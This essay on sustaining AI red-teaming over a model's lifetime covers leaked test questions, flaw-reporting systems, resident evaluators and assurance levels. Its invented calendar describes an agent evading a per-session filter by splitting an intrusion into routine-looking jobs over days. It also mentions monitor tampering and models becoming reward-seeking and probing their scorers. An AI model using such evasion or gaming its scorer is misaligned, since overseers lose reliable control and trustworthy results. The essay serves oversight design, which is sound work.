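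Secret tests also become less useful over time. Once a developer has trained on the questions, deliberately or not, a high score may show only that the model remembers the answers. Testers can divide a secret reserve of questions into batches and use a new batch each time. If a model does much better on an old batch than on a fresh one of equal difficulty, the old questions have probably leaked. This comparison requires fairly large batches, because with 50 questions in each, luck alone could produce a difference of up to about 20 percentage points. Somebody also has to write new questions every year, or the reserve will run out.

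Testers can use old versions of the model to measure how much other people's improvements have added. If the release checkpoint scored 38% with the scaffold of that time and now scores 47% with a new one, the 9-point gain comes from the scaffold rather than new training. Testers who repeat this every year can set a safety buffer using a measured yearly gain instead of a guess. METR couldn't retest all the models it had once measured, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

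Storing a checkpoint is cheap, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up only 2 terabytes. Keeping it usable is harder, because someone has to maintain the software and hardware that run it and guard another copy of the weights. The agreement should promise access to the release version for the whole programme, even after the developer stops selling it. Testers should run it every few months to check that it still works, and compare its digital fingerprint with the one they recorded at release to check that it hasn't changed.

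### Flaws that other people find

Outside researchers and ordinary users will find failures that the hired testers missed, but they can report them only if they can work out whom to tell. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases in *FLARE-AI*. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that some of these systems existed. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its programme for AI vulnerabilities accepts reports of only three.

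The forms vary widely in length. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. To fix a flaw, developers need to know which version of the model it affects and whether the reporter used the website, the programming interface or another company's product, but most forms ask for little more than the model's name. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and eight pass reports on to other organisations. Someone who finds an attack that works on several companies' models usually has to report it several times.

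Reporters can also get into legal trouble. If a model produces sexual images of children, for example, sending the evidence may itself be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems had instructions for this.

Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields. It creates a report that software can read and that the reporter can send to several developers and databases at once. Security researchers tried it on real flaws they had found earlier. This shows that a shared form is workable, but there is no evidence yet that it makes developers fix flaws faster.

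A reporting system decays when nobody answers the reports. Researchers who get no reply may post the attack on social media, where anyone can copy it. A lasting programme needs a named person who acknowledges each report, tries to reproduce the attack and enters the report in the register.

### People and money

If a whole team leaves at once, its successors will inherit a list of attacks that they may not know how to repeat. A team of six could instead replace two people every eight months. Each person would then stay for two years, and four experienced people would remain at each changeover to train the newcomers.

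Staff won't stay if their jobs depend on a grant that ends in six months. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. A non-profit that funds its own work is more independent of the developer, but it relies on donors, who may lose interest. Funders should commit money for the whole programme at the start and set some aside for tests that can't be planned in advance. Otherwise regular reviews will use up the budget, leaving no money to respond to an incident.

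### How other industries do it

American regulators keep inspectors permanently in some workplaces. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has staff on site all year at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Federal law forbids slaughterhouses to kill animals for food unless an inspector is present. A meat company therefore gains nothing by delaying inspectors, whereas an AI developer can keep working while it argues with evaluators about access.

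Resident inspectors can grow friendly with the people they inspect, or hope to work for them later. Banking, nuclear power and financial auditing all have rules on rotation or cooling-off periods for this reason. Residents may also be too few for the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, while large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice. This is one vendor's opinion, but the investigators of the Hugging Face breach did have to leave much of their reading to unreliable AI agents.

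The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, is closer to red-teaming. It requires the more important firms to carry out a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, in which a red team attacks the firm's live systems with methods that criminals or states have used. A firm that uses its own staff has to bring in outsiders for at least every third test. The law also requires simpler tests of critical systems every year.

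AI developers could copy the combination of frequent simple tests and occasional realistic attacks. But three years is far too long between the realistic ones, because a developer may have replaced the model, its tools and its monitors by then. Even at a bank, a realistic attack shows only what one team managed to do in one period, and a system installed the following month could go almost three years without one.

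A tracking test, a six-monthly review, a resident team and a channel for outside reports could each catch problems the others miss, provided they don't all use the same prompts. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar approach in food safety, where farmers, processing plants and government inspectors each test milk with their own methods in case another check has missed contamination.

### Four levels of assurance

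A long programme doesn't automatically justify more confidence than a short one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit of a whole company. Red-team results are part of the evidence at each level. The costs below are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Cost |
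|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Interface access to several versions, some internal information | Abilities that need advanced elicitation; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews, some continuous monitoring | Problems in anything they didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
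| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

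Auditors at AAL-1 rely mostly on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume the company isn't deliberately deceiving them. AAL-4 is meant to convince even a rival government. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

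METR's ongoing work at Anthropic could last as long as an AAL-3 audit, and METR sees much of what the company's own risk assessors see. But it has only six people, while AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors with authority to examine any system or decision, so AAL-2 seems a fairer comparison. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are also long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo is testing four claims about OpenAI's models, which is much narrower than auditing the company.

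At AAL-3, a certificate would automatically become invalid after a material change. Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding what is material, but AI auditors have not yet agreed on any. If every small update counts, the certificate will almost never be valid, but it may stay valid after the system is given a dangerous new permission if only a new model counts. A list of triggers like the one above is a reasonable starting point.

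### An illustration: three years with one model

The following calendar is an invented example for a hosted model that solves 38% of a set of hacking tasks at release. Its developer has promised to add protections if the score passes 46%. Besides the tests listed, software runs a tracking test every week.

| Month | Reason for the test | Staff | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Planned release | 6 people, 20 days | Helpful-only version, raw reasoning, fine-tuning, filters on and off | 38%; the developer fixes 14 ways round the safeguards |
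| 3 | Outsiders publish a better scaffold | 2 people, 5 days | As before | 41% |
| 6 | Six months have passed | 4 people, 15 days | As before | 43%; two old fixes no longer work |
| 10 | A researcher reports a flaw | 2 people, 3 days | Filter logs added | The developer fixes it and the retest succeeds |
| 12 | Six months have passed | 4 people, 15 days | As before | 47%; the developer limits hacking help to vetted customers |
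| 17 | Unannounced check | 2 people, 3 days | On site, with live monitors and the review queue | Serious flags wait four days for a reviewer |
| 18 | Six months have passed | 4 people, 15 days | Successor model added | Three old attacks also work on the successor |
| 24 | Six months have passed | 4 people, 15 days | As before | Reviewers now read serious flags within a day |
| 26 | Agents get permission to schedule their own later sessions | 3 people, 10 days | Release checkpoint with the new tool | **Late failure:** the filter misses an attack spread over four days |
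| 27 | Retest of the fix | 2 people, 4 days | As before | The first fix fails, the second works |
| 30 | Six months have passed | 4 people, 15 days | As before | No new serious findings |
| 33 | Software update | 1 person, 2 days | As before | An automatic test shows that the update has undone the fix from month 27 |
| 36 | The developer retires the model | 4 people, 5 days | Release checkpoint and all records | The team passes the register to the successor's testers |

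In month 26, the developer lets agents schedule later sessions and leave notes for themselves. The filter checks one session at a time. Testers ask an agent to break into a practice network through 11 small jobs over four days. Each job looks like routine maintenance, so the filter allows all of them. Even a more thorough release test could not have found this, because the agent could not yet carry a plan from one session to the next.

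The testers then give the release checkpoint the same permission, and the attack works there too. From this, the developer learns that the newest round of training isn't the cause and that the filter has to change. After the first fix, the filter reads the last 24 hours of an agent's sessions, but the testers defeat it by leaving two days between jobs. The second fix links all sessions that share notes, however far apart they are.

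If the programme had tested only every six months, it would not have tested the new permission until month 30, four months after the developer introduced it. If it had tested only at release, the developer might have learned of the failure from a victim.

The tests take 502 person-days in total, or about 4,000 hours. At the earlier rate of $150 an hour, that costs about $600,000 over three years, not including computing or management. Only about a quarter of the time goes into the release test.

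### Do developers retire models too quickly for this?

A developer that plans to replace its model in a year may object that a three-year programme makes no sense. Testers do lose some of their work with each replacement, especially what they have learned about one model's quirks.

A fault found in one model can persist in its successors. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, became more reward-seeking during training. OpenAI seems not to have fully fixed this in later models, since investigators found that the agents in the Hugging Face breach also had a strong tendency to try to work out how their scorer worked. A developer may also use the same filters, monitors, tools and staff for successive models. The programme should therefore cover the developer's whole line of products and carry its register over from each model to the next. Testers can run every old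 attack on a new model in its first days, then drop those that depend on features it doesn't have.

The objection doesn't apply to open-weight models, because people can keep using their copies after the developer has moved on. The developer can't recall those copies, but testers can use later results to warn users and show the developer what to expect from its next release.

### Will resident evaluators grow too close to their hosts?

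Rotation and off-site review reduce the risk that resident evaluators adopt the developer's views, but who picks the replacements also matters. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the outside reviewers the company chooses for its Risk Reports, and a similar body could approve new resident evaluators.

A yearly visit by a fresh team would provide a more direct check. The visitors test the same systems without seeing the register, and then the two teams compare their findings. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the residents have found *a* flaws, the visitors *b*, and both teams *m* of the same ones, the total is roughly

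*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*.

Suppose the residents have found 20 flaws and the visitors find 10, of which 5 are already in the register. The estimated total is 20 × 10 / 5 = 40. The two teams have found 25, so about 15 remain. If most of the visitors' new finds are in an area the residents had stopped testing, the residents may have come to trust it too much.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes *m* too large and the estimate too low. The visitors should therefore come from a different organisation and bring their own methods.
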